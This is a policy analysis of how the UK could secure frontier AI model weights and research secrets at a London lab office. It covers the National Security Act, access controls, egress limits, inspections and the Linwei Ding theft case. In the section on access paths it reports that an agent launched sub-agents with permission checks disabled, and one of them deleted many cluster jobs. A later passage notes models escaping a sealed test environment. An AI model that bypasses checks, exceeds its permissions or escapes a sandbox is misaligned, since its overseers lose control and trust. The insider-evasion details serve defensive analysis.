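The criminal law protects some commercial secrets whether or not the government has classified them. Under section 2 of the *National Security Act 2023*, a person who obtains, copies or discloses a trade secret without authorisation can go to prison for up to 14 years. The person must know, or have reason to know, that the conduct is unauthorised, and there must be a link to a foreign power. A trade secret is information that experts in the field do not generally know, that would lose value if they did, and that a reasonable person would expect its holder to protect. The weights of an unreleased model seem to meet this definition easily.

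In a very similar case in the government's *Explanatory Notes*, an employee gives sensitive AI technology, known only to a few people at the company, to someone who works for a foreign power, and both commit an offence. In another example, an employee passes on the access codes to secret plans for clean energy technology, and the recipient opens the plans from overseas. A London researcher who gave her login to a foreign spy would be in much the same position.

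However, if everything happens outside the UK, section 2 applies only when the trade secret is in the possession or under the control of a "UK person", such as a British company or someone who lives in the UK. A hacker abroad who broke into an American data centre and copied an American company's weights would therefore probably not commit an offence under section 2. If the hacker used a stolen London login, prosecutors might argue that part of the conduct took place in Britain, or that a British company had some control over the weights, but those arguments look uncertain.

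Section 1 carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment and applies anywhere in the world, but it protects only information to which access is restricted, or can reasonably be expected to be restricted, to protect the safety or interests of the UK. The information need not be classified. A prosecutor could argue that the weights of a model capable of serious cyber attacks meet this test. The defence would reply that the company restricts access to protect its business. The prosecutor would also have to show that the thief had a purpose prejudicial to the UK, which section 2 does not require.

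#### Prohibited places

The Act also creates offences of entering, inspecting or otherwise accessing a "prohibited place", including by electronic means. Some sites qualify automatically, including buildings used to develop equipment or capabilities for the armed forces. The Ministry of Defence's *The National Security Act 2023* (2024) told suppliers that any premises they use for such work count by default, even a single room. That notice is no longer on the ministry's public list, but the Act itself includes parts of buildings. The third floor in the sonar example would therefore probably be a prohibited place because of the naval work, whatever its clearance status, but the other floors would not.

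A minister can add sites under section 8 after considering their purpose and the information or technology they contain. Ministers have already used this power outside defence. One set of regulations covers parts of the civil nuclear industry, according to its *Explanatory Note*, and *The National Security Act 2023 (Prohibited Place) Regulations 2024* designate one specified site. A minister could in principle designate an AI company's London office, or a British data centre that held model weights, without any contract or sponsor. The minister could also designate a type of building by description to avoid publishing a list of addresses.

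Designation would make intruders easier to prosecute and let police order people away from the site. It would not require the company to improve the site's physical security, and it could not apply to data centres in the United States.

### Proposals for a scheme for AI companies

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed extending facility security clearance to AI companies, or creating an equivalent for them. On 12 October 2026, the government announced measures against AI risks in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the plans include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. An official who wants a scheme for AI sites should ask the Cabinet Office whether those changes could accommodate one. The campaign group ControlAI has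 drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, but its purpose is to prohibit superintelligence.

A voluntary scheme would not need a new law. The government could publish a standard for offices whose staff can reach frontier weights, and inspect companies that agreed to it. DSIT's memorandum with Google DeepMind shows that such companies will sign non-binding agreements. But a company could withdraw as soon as an inspector asked for something expensive.

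A compulsory scheme would almost certainly need an Act of Parliament to define which companies it covered, give inspectors a right of entry and set penalties. There is a precedent in the civil nuclear industry, where regulations made in 2003 require site operators to follow a security plan that the regulator has approved, whether or not they have a government contract.

Existing powers do not go this far. The government can screen takeovers of cleared suppliers, but this has little to do with how a supplier guards its models. Export controls could restrict the transfer of some models abroad, but 3PB's *AI and Intellectual Property* argues that a model counts as controlled technology only if it contains or conveys technical information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Most commercial models may well fall outside that definition.

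Political support for compulsory office inspections also looks unlikely. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it regulated alone. Ministers could raise the same objection to inspections, and a company that disliked the inspections could move its most trusted researchers to California.

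### When someone cites a clearance as proof

A company's announcement that its London office is "List X approved" does not show that its models are secure, for the reasons above. The announcement is also a bad sign in itself. Suppliers are not allowed to publicise a clearance, so the company is either breaking the rules or using the term loosely.

The rules allow private claims to officials, which are harder to catch. An official could write in a briefing on model theft that the company "holds FSC", and a minister might take this to mean that somebody has checked the weights. It would be more accurate to write something like "the ministry has cleared the third floor of the London office to hold SECRET material for one contract". Anyone who hears a broader claim should ask which site and contract it refers to, and where the weights are.

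A company without clearance may still guard its weights better than a rival that has a cleared floor. It may lack clearance only because it never wanted secret government work.

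## Tracing the access paths from London to the weights

An ordinary office laptop's usefulness as a route to the weights depends mainly on what its user is permitted to do on the systems that hold them. Two researchers with the same job title may sit at neighbouring desks, but one may only be able to send questions to a model while the other can open the files that contain its weights.

### Three kinds of access

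Query access only lets someone send questions to a model, as customers do. Staff may also be able to query unreleased models or versions without the usual safeguards.

A thief who gets only query access loses it as soon as the company notices. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it on models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic cut the contractors off within 90 minutes of learning about it. Because they had not taken any weights, they could not keep using the models.

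Query access still allows distillation, a weaker kind of copying that trains another model on the first one's answers. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT and Gemini, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). But anyone with a customer account can attempt distillation, so a London employee who can only query released models adds little to the risk.

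The King's Cross researcher improving a model's coding would need experiment access, meaning permission to train the model further or to record the calculations inside it, but not to copy the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting the number of people who can reach the weights without anyone else's agreement. To make that practical, developers would do their normal work through special interfaces, which the company could then harden against attack. The paper presents this as a goal, so it is not evidence of how many people at Google DeepMind can reach the weights alone today.

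The protection depends heavily on how much the interface allows. A researcher's program runs on the machines that hold the weights in memory, so if the interface accepts any program, she could write one that includes the weights in its results. An interface that offers a fixed set of tasks and returns only graphs and short samples is much safer, but it is frustrating to use because researchers often need to try something its designers didn't anticipate.

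The third kind is read access, which is permission to open or copy the weight files. Some engineers presumably need it to move checkpoints between data centres or repair damaged storage. Automated accounts that load models onto chips need similar access.

#### Why headcount is a poor guide

Suppose, for illustration, that each login has a 1% chance of being stolen by a spy in a given year, independently of the others. If 50 people in London can each read the weights on their own, the spy has about a 40% chance of getting at least one of their logins that year. If only five people can, the chance is about 5%.

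Suppose the company requires two of these people to act together. The chance that the spy gets at least two logins is about 9% with 50 people and 0.1% with five. This rule therefore helps much more when the group is small. Real spies choose their targets and may fool an honest colleague into approving a request, so the true figures would differ. But an office of 2,000 in which five people can read the weights could easily be safer than an office of 200 in which 50 can.

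The published staff numbers are not enough to make this calculation for any of the three companies. OpenAI's 30 or so London researchers and Anthropic's 60 safety researchers probably include many with experiment access, since it is hard to modify a model or study its internals just by asking it questions. The number of London staff with read access could be zero.

Experiment access also matters because Anthropic does not count "sophisticated" insiders among the threats that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security, used for its more dangerous models, is meant to stop. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A London researcher who trains models on a cluster almost certainly meets this definition, whatever her hacking skills.

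### From a desk in King's Cross to an American cluster

When Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in May 2025, it counted more than 100 new controls. In its February 2026 risk report, it picked out ten that protect model weights. Its next risk report, in August, listed ten again, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added changes the company had made since April.

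The table follows the access path of a London researcher at a company like Anthropic. The controls in the last column are documented, but the locations and controllers are inferred from how large companies usually arrange such systems.

| Step | Probable location | Who probably controls it | Controls that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | London | Her employer and her manager | Permissions limited to what her role needs |
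| Device | London, or wherever she takes it | The company's central security team | Only approved software runs; only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights |
| Login | Her security key is in London; the service that checks it is in a data centre | The central security team | A physical key; privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour |
| Company network | Begins in London and ends in the US | The company and its network suppliers | Sensitive systems are separate from the rest; privileged requests from unapproved network locations fail |
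| Cluster gateway | US | The company, with its cloud provider | Outbound traffic blocked by default; limits on the speed of transfers |
| Permission | A record in a central system; the approver could be anywhere | The parent company | A second employee must approve access to weights |
| System holding the weights | US | The developer controls the files; Amazon, Google or another owner controls the machines | Blocks on saving weights outside approved storage; central logging and alarms |

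#### The London end

The first control, least privilege, means that an account has only the permissions its owner's work requires. A lawyer in the same office should not be able to start a training job, and neither should an attacker who has taken over his laptop.

Allowlisting lets the laptop run only programs on an approved list, whereas the usual approach is to try to recognise malicious ones. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A skilled attacker might find a flaw in a program already on the list.

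The physical key protects against fake login pages. It responds only to the genuine site's address, so if a researcher types her password into a convincing copy, a thief still can't use it to log in to her account. The hourly login limits how long a thief can use a session that is already open.

Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources unless they come from approved network locations, so a thief can't use stolen credentials from his own computer. If the London office is an approved location, a spy has a good reason to get a device onto the office network. If approval depends on a central gateway that staff can also reach from home, the building matters much less. A company could also approve London for other operations but not for read access, so that nobody in the office could open the weight files directly, whatever their job title. An assessor should ask which of these arrangements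 applies.

#### The American end

An employee who wants to reach the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic points out that this makes a single stolen account less useful. It also gives the security team fewer sessions to watch, because most staff have no access at any given moment.

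The later steps matter most if the thief has already taken over the laptop while the researcher is working. The thief's requests then come from an approved device on an approved network with a valid login, so the checks at the London end give no reason to block them. The main remaining obstacles are the researcher's limited permissions, the colleague who must approve the request and the gateway the data must pass through to leave.

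The machines that hold the weights usually belong to a company other than the model's developer. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including access approval, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. An outsider would need both the partner's records and Anthropic's to confirm that these controls are in place.

#### AI agents on the same path

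A list of employees will miss some of the accounts on the path, because researchers increasingly give work to AI agents, which can run commands on a cluster without a person approving each one. In an incident that ai.rud.is describes, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use and learned what had happened only because the jobs disappeared.

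Anthropic believes that the agent made a mistake while trying to delete its own jobs, and has since added controls that would very likely have stopped it from skipping the checks. There are no reports that any weights left the cluster. But if a London researcher can start agents there, an assessor should record what the agents can do as well as what the researcher can do. In August, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, but it did not give the numbers.

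#### What the published list leaves out

In February 2026, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would take more investment than it had yet made. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic took much the same position in August and added that no frontier developer met that standard. ASL-3 therefore does not cover a foreign intelligence service that recruits a researcher in King's Cross, although that is probably the threat a British official worries about most.

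The published versions also omit details that could help an attacker. Anthropic removed part of its description of two-person approval in February. In August it removed caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which. That is a sensible precaution, but readers can't tell whether a control covers every system or has large exceptions, so the list is better evidence of which controls Anthropic has built than of how completely those controls work.

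All of this comes from Anthropic's own account of itself. An assessor looking at Google DeepMind or OpenAI should ask for the same table, with the locations and controllers filled in, rather than assume that they work as Anthropic does.

### How long a copy would take

Of all these controls, egress limits are the one that best exploits the nature of model weights. Passwords and designs are small, and a thief can send them out in moments. Weights are enormous, so a slow enough connection makes stealing them a long job. The time it takes is:

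time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bits per second

A parameter is a single weight, and a byte is 8 bits. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it would take 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s), which is about as fast as good home broadband, and 185 days at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s).

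| Speed of transfer | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Share copied after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | All |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | All |
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | All |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 38% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 4% |

Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", so the example is probably the right order of magnitude. It doesn't give the speed limits it uses. When Anthropic launched the controls in 2025, *Activating ASL3 protections* called them preliminary and said the company expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would find it very hard to finish stealing the weights before anyone noticed. Anthropic now goes further by blocking all outbound traffic from its clusters by default. Only approved connections can carry anything out, and the speed limit matters for those.

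A speed limit only delays a theft, so someone still has to notice it before the copying finishes. The contractors in the April incident used their API key for weeks before a tip reached Anthropic. If a theft of weights went unnoticed for four weeks, a thief limited to 10 Mbit/s would finish with more than a week to spare. At 1 Mbit/s, the thief would have about 15% of the file, which would almost certainly be useless as a model.

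#### Why the limit belongs at the cluster

If the company put the limit on the London office's internet connection instead, a thief with a stolen London login could have the cluster send the weights straight to a rented server in a third country. The office's connection would carry only a few short commands.

A limit at the edge of the cluster catches that transfer, because the data has to cross the edge wherever it is going. The limit works the same way whether the login belongs to someone in San Francisco, a researcher in a hotel or an automated account, and it does not depend on the company correctly judging who is trustworthy. If only the weights are considered, a well-enforced limit in Indiana may therefore protect them better than any single improvement to a building in King's Cross.

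#### Where limits are weak

A cluster that serves customers must send out a lot of data. If it generates a million word fragments a second, at roughly four bytes each, its replies alone take up 32 Mbit/s. A thief who could use that much capacity could copy out a 2-terabyte model in under six days. Serving clusters therefore need good monitoring of what data leaves as well as how fast, while a research cluster can probably manage with a much lower limit on its outbound data rate.

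Data centres that train a model together also exchange huge amounts of data. A company can't slow that connection without slowing the training, so it has to include all the linked sites within the protected boundary and protect the cable between them. Copies of the weights also have to reach the cloud partners that serve the model. Each of these routes needs an exception to the company's controls. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining tasks.

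Compressing the example model to half a byte per parameter would also shrink the file, cutting the 185 days to 93, probably with some loss of quality. Somebody at the company must be able to change the limit, so that person's account needs at least as much protection as the weights.

The software that enforces a block can have flaws. OpenAI has disclosed that its models used a previously unknown vulnerability to get out of a sealed test environment, as Anthropic notes in explaining its own changes. That environment was for testing models rather than storing weights, but a "blocked by default" rule also depends on software.

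Network limits do very little to protect anything small. A 100-kilobyte note on an unpublished training method could be sent out in less than a second at 1 Mbit/s, which is one reason research secrets need protection in London itself. Distillation is also hard to catch this way. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they noticeably improve another model on high-risk tests. At 20 kilobytes each, 10,000 transcripts would be one ten-thousandth the size of the example model. A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the data centre.

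Anthropic has said that it may eventually need to keep weights on air-gapped networks. This would affect a London office more than any of the current controls do. Staff there could no longer reach those weights from ordinary laptops, so the company would have to either give up work that needs them in London or extend the isolated network to a secure room there. Such a room would give direct access to the system that holds the weights, which would make something like site accreditation much more useful.

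### The record of weight theft

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case seems to have become public since, although 2026 brought many other security incidents, including the contractors' use of Mythos Preview and the distillation campaigns.

This is mildly reassuring at best. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not know that anything has been taken, and a company that does know may prefer to keep quiet. A state that had stolen a model would probably run it in secret. Bengio and colleagues also mention other breaches at leading AI companies, including one of Microsoft's email systems, and cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

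Disclosure may improve. Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for AI law in June 2026 that classes unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". But even a strict duty to report thefts would cover only those a company had detected.

### What an inspector could check from London

With the company's permission, a British inspector could learn a good deal about access to the weights in an afternoon, without leaving King's Cross. She could try to run a harmless unapproved program on a randomly chosen laptop. She could ask a researcher to try to log in without a security key, and then from a personal laptop. She could watch someone request access to a dummy weight file to see whether the request needs a second person's approval, and check an hour later whether a privileged session has closed. If the researcher repeated these tests from home, the inspector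 would learn how much protection the building adds.

These tests would show that the controls worked for those people on that day. They could not show that nobody is exempt. For that, the inspector would need evidence from the company's central and American systems:

- every account, human or automated, that can read the weights or run experiments on them, with the owner's location;
- a sample of approved requests, with the reasons given and the time the approver took;
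- the egress limits in force, every exception to them and the people who can change either;
- records of alarms, including false ones, and what the security team did about them;
- the cloud provider's account of which of its own staff can reach the machines.

The time the approver took may be the most revealing item. If colleagues approve nearly every request within a few seconds, they are probably not reading the requests.

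The company could show most of this on a screen in London, but the inspector would see only what the American parent chose to show and could not independently check whether it was complete. A live test would be better evidence. The security team could place a file of random numbers, as large as the real weights, on the same storage and try to send it out by an unapproved route while the inspector watched. She could then see whether the transfer stopped, how much data had left by then and whether an alarm reached a person.

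Tests by outsiders could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic holds general security certifications, such as ISO 27001, that involve outside auditors. ai.rud.is reports that a staff member at METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks in February and March 2026 trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. The tester found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. A British official could ask to see similar test results for the egress limits and the approval system.

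There is no agreed method for such an audit yet. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research which areas of AI security most needed work. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, but the ranking came from the experts.

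Confidential computing, which ranked fourth, uses special hardware to protect weights while a chip is processing them. Some versions can also produce a cryptographic certificate of the software a machine is running. If AI clusters supported this reliably, an inspector in London could check a certificate from a machine in Indiana instead of trusting a screenshot. For now, inspecting the American side depends on the parent company's cooperation.

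## Securing the London site and its people

A company's London managers can improve security in their own building much more easily than they can change the rules at a data centre in Indiana. Doing so would do little to protect weights stored in America, but a research office contains other things that a rival or a foreign state would want, some of them much easier to steal than weights.

### What there is to steal

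The table lists what a London research office probably contains, judging by the work that the companies say they do there.

| Item | Where a thief could get at it | How much a secure building helps |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, as people to bribe, threaten or befriend | Anywhere | Very little |
| What the staff know | Wherever they go, including their next job | Very little |
| Conversations | Desks, meeting rooms, nearby pubs, video calls | A lot for meetings inside, if nobody has dialled in |
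| Research plans and results | Whiteboards and printouts; shared documents on company servers | A lot for whiteboards, little for shared documents |
| Code | Company servers, with copies on laptops | Little |
| Laptops and phones | The office by day; trains and homes afterwards | Partly |
| Login credentials | Security keys, and sessions left open on laptops | Partly |

Most of these items leave the building every evening or can be reached from outside it. Securing the building gives the most protection to whiteboards, printouts and conversations.

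### Why methods are easier to steal than weights

A researcher can remember algorithmic secrets and pass them on in conversation, whereas reading out the weights of a two-trillion-parameter model at one number a second would take about 63,000 years. An unpublished method, such as a better schedule for changing the step size during training, might fit in a sentence. Knowing which expensive experiments failed also helps a rival, who can then skip them.

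The controls that protect weights don't work well for research methods. Egress limits don't restrict conversation, and requiring a second person's approval can't control what a researcher remembers. A company could restrict read access to the weights to five people, but a much larger group has to discuss methods to do its job.

Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, though newer models will overtake it. A stolen method takes longer to use, because the thief needs chips and capable engineers, but it can improve every model they train afterwards. The method loses its value once somebody publishes or rediscovers it. I would not assume either is always the greater loss.

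Many useful secrets, such as the design of a chip or the code that keeps thousands of chips working together, are too detailed to remember, so a thief needs documents. These documents are tiny compared with model weights. Office security is most useful against document theft and eavesdropping, which is the best reason to pay for it when no weights are on site.

### Measures for the building

**Zoned areas** keep most staff out of the most sensitive rooms. A company could put the team working on its next model on a floor that only their badges open. That would reduce casual snooping, but the team's documents would also need separate permissions, or staff on other floors could still read them.

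**Visitor control** starts with registration and escorts. On a site with clearance, visitors need a reason to see classified material, the right vetting and prior approval from whoever is responsible for it. The Ministry of Defence lists system and hardware engineers among likely visitors. They deserve particular attention at an AI company because someone repairing a network switch may spend an hour alone with it. Fire and safety inspectors have a legal right to enter, so the policy suggests escorting them or covering secret items.

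A company can use **device rules** to ban personal phones from sensitive rooms, disable USB storage on work laptops and block uploads to personal email and cloud accounts. Blocking uploads works wherever the laptop is, so it protects more than a rule that applies only inside the building.

**Protected meeting rooms** are for conversations that would help a rival who overheard them. The ministry's rules require one named person to be in charge of security at a classified meeting, even if someone from another organisation chairs it. That person has a list of attendees and checks that nobody can watch or listen from outside, which may mean sweeping the room for bugs. The chair explains any special arrangements at the start, such as switching off phones. During breaks, someone locks and guards the room or puts the papers away securely.

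A video call undoes much of this protection, because the secure room covers only the London end of the conversation if half the team joins from San Francisco.

### Measures for the people

**Pre-employment checks** in government work begin with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, which covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions. Any company can make similar checks on its recruits to catch false identities and invented job histories.

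**Continuing oversight**, which government calls aftercare, matters more for staff who joined honestly and changed later. It includes regular security appraisals, reports of changes in personal circumstances and a process for dealing with incidents. Managers are often the first to notice that someone has money trouble or has started asking about other teams' work, so they need to know whom to tell.

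Under **travel reporting**, staff tell the security team when they are going to a country whose intelligence services are likely to take an interest. The team can then brief them, lend them a clean laptop and ask afterwards whether anybody approached them. Cleared suppliers must brief staff before an overseas visit for classified work, and staff may never leave classified papers unattended in a hotel room, even in the safe.

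**Leaver procedures** should end every login, collect every device and review what the person has recently copied. The review should start when she resigns, since she may have weeks of notice left to work.

#### What IPSA adds

IPSA mainly covers these last four measures. It accredits a company to sponsor its own staff for national security vetting and to look after them once they have it. The UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA)* (2021) requires a company to hold a defence contract or subcontract and either have at least 20 vetted people or expect to within three years. A company that doesn't qualify can ask its government customer to sponsor people instead.

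An accredited company needs policies on baseline checks, travel, incidents and discipline, and a record of who holds which clearance and why. It must also monitor staff behaviour to spot anything suspicious and to identify people who could be coerced. It has to decide in advance which behaviour it will look for and how it will respond.

The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide* asks accredited companies for a yearly return that counts security incidents and trips to "high threat" countries, which the centre lists for them. Companies also submit new evidence about their policies every three years. The centre tells them to leave out their live registers of incidents and vetted staff, so its assessors rely heavily on written policies and totals. A company with good paperwork might therefore do well even if its managers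 don't look for problems.

IPSA's standards apply only to vetted people and do not cover locks, visitors or meeting rooms. If 25 staff on the third floor are vetted for a naval contract, IPSA covers those 25 but not the researchers upstairs who train commercial models. The company could choose to apply the same standards to the researchers, but nobody from the government would check that it had.

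#### What vetting can and can't find

Security Check, the usual level of national security vetting, covers criminal records, credit history and MI5's records. Developed Vetting, for frequent access to TOP SECRET material, adds a long interview and a closer look at finances. A company can get either for a researcher only if she needs access to classified material or to a site that requires vetting, so working on valuable models isn't enough by itself.

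Vetting is better at finding existing problems, such as serious debts or a hidden conviction, than at predicting new ones. It will probably miss someone who is honest today but gets a tempting job offer three years later. It also does nothing to stop a spy from taking over an honest researcher's laptop.

### The case of Linwei Ding

The best public record of an insider stealing AI secrets from a frontier company concerns Linwei Ding, a Google engineer in California. He joined in 2019 and worked on the software that runs Google's AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023.

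He copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. This helped him avoid immediate detection, probably because the system monitoring for stolen files registered new PDFs rather than the originals.

The files described Google's chips, the systems built from them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, but did not include a model's weights. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of more than 2,000 pages, which may count only those that contained trade secrets.

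At 100 kilobytes a page, even the larger total would be about 1.4 gigabytes. With an egress limit of 1 megabit per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about six months, but Ding would have needed only about three hours.

#### How Google found out

Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from October 2022 and attended meetings with the start-up's investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company there. According to the indictment, he did not tell Google about either business.

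Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had uploaded them because he wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the files he had uploaded earlier. According to the US Department of Justice, he downloaded those earlier files to his own computer later that month. He resigned on 26 December.

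Three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese company. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of which was more than 19 months old.

Google's investigators also looked at the cameras by the entrance to Ding's building. According to the indictment, another employee had scanned Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December while Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work. On 8 December, the badge system recorded him at the office in California while he was answering an investigator's questions, presumably by phone or video from China.

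#### The outcome

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge let the trade secret convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

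Ding, the former Google engineer, was sentenced to one year less a day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

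The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files to anybody. The damage may therefore have been small, but Google had no way to limit it once the files were in his account. A British prosecutor using section 2 of the National Security Act would also need to show a link to a foreign power, and could have the same difficulty as the American prosecutors.

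### Which office measures would have caught him

Google already had most of the measures described above, including guards, cameras, restricted floors, escorted visitors, security training and a system that monitored data transfers. Ding had permission to see the files for his job, so locked doors and visitor rules could not stop him. Pre-employment checks would not have caught him either, because he joined three years before his first upload and the first known outside job offer.

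A guard comparing faces with photographs, or a turnstile with a monitored camera, might have stopped the colleague from faking Ding's attendance on 4 December, but by then the main theft had been over for seven months. Google also had an alarm for when an employee's badge and login were used in different places at once, but nothing in the indictment indicates that it helped catch Ding. An assessor should therefore treat badge records as evidence of where a badge has been, not necessarily its holder, and check some of them against camera footage.

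Travel reporting would have had a better chance of catching him. Five months in China would have stood out in a yearly return, and a manager might have asked why he was there, though he could have said he was visiting family. Google automatically restricted the network access of staff in China, yet he still uploaded files from there in December 2023.

A block on personal cloud accounts would have stopped the method Ding used, but it may have been awkward for Google, which sells cloud storage and uses it internally. Ding could have photographed his screen instead. At five seconds a page, 14,000 pages would have taken more than 19 hours, though he might have settled for fewer pages.

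I think a fuller investigation on 8 December would have helped most. Google had caught him moving files and was already logging his transfers, so a search of his past activity would probably have revealed the earlier uploads before he copied them to his own computer. Google accepted a signed statement instead. A routine check for outside businesses might have worked even sooner, because he was pitching to investors under his own name.

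The judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A trained spy would presumably leave fewer traces. But this one case can't show how many similar thefts Google stopped early.

### Where the remote-working rule fits

The Ministry of Defence allows a supplier's security controller to approve remote work on material up to OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE with the right safeguards. It rarely permits remote work on its SECRET material, and only with prior written consent from the government's security adviser, so in practice people who work on that material have to do so on site.

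Requiring staff to work on site suits cases where the secrets are kept in the office and an employee might want to take them home. When the model is held in a US data centre, a researcher in King's Cross works on it remotely even from her office desk, so requiring her to come in only gives her a better guarded place to work from.

The rule does not apply to commercial weights, but a company could adopt a version of it. Staff could query released models from anywhere, but would have to be in a controlled room to run experiments on the next model. The systems in America would have to enforce this by refusing experiment requests from outside such a room.

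The room would make it harder to film her screen, stand over her or use a laptop stolen from her home. She could still misuse her own permissions, as Ding did. The room could even help her look trustworthy if the security team treated everything from it as safe.

### What the measures cost

Training jobs run overnight and sometimes fail when the office is closed. Suppose a job on 10,000 chips crashes at 11 p.m. and the only person who can fix it has to wait until the office opens at 8 a.m. At $2 per chip per hour, the idle chips would cost $180,000. The company could let her restart an approved job from home but not change the code, which would avoid much of the cost and keep most of the protection.

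The harm from restricting discussion is harder to estimate. Researchers often solve problems by talking to someone from another team, and a company that splits them into separate compartments will lose some of those conversations without knowing what they would have produced. This loss may matter more to an AI laboratory than to a factory making a weapon whose design is finished.

Staffing is another difficulty because AI companies recruit from all over the world, whereas vetting usually requires five years of residence in Britain for Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A cleared supplier must also tell the government when it appoints a foreign or dual national to a post that can influence who works on classified material. A company that extended vetting-style rules to its whole London office could lose many of the people it opened the office to hire.

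Rules about undeclared businesses and unusual transfers target the conduct that exposed Ding. Keeping Chinese researchers away from sensitive work because Ding is a Chinese national would exclude many honest people and miss thieves of other nationalities. In Britain, rejecting people for ordinary commercial jobs because of their nationality would probably also be unlawful.

Strict rules can also push sensitive work into less secure places. If the secure floor bans phones and takes ten minutes to enter, people will discuss their ideas in the kitchen upstairs or on a call from home. The security team should check how often staff use the protected rooms. If a room is rarely used, staff may have nothing secret to discuss, but more likely they find the room inconvenient.

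### Whether a spy would simply try another office

Some security professionals would start with people and offices because insiders already have the access that an outside hacker has to gain. Ding needed no technical skill beyond making a PDF. Anthropic also admits that its main security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. These professionals would therefore see a London office with hundreds of researchers as a serious weakness, wherever the weights are stored.

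The public record probably exaggerates how often insiders are responsible, though. Prosecutors can arrest an engineer in California much more easily than a hacker working for a foreign government, and a company may never notice the hacker.

The opposing view is that an attacker will choose the easiest office. Suppose a foreign service would have to pay £1 million to recruit someone with the necessary access in London, San Francisco or Zurich. If better security raises the London price to £10 million, the service can still pay £1 million in either of the other cities, so the company has spent money without raising the minimum cost of obtaining the weights.

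That argument is strong when all the offices have the same access, as they may well do for weights, but weaker for work that happens mainly in London. OpenAI has said that its London staff will own key components of its research, so some of what they know may be hard to find in another office, at least until they share it with colleagues there. Spies also can't always switch targets freely, because an intelligence service with a contact in King's Cross may have nobody in Zurich.

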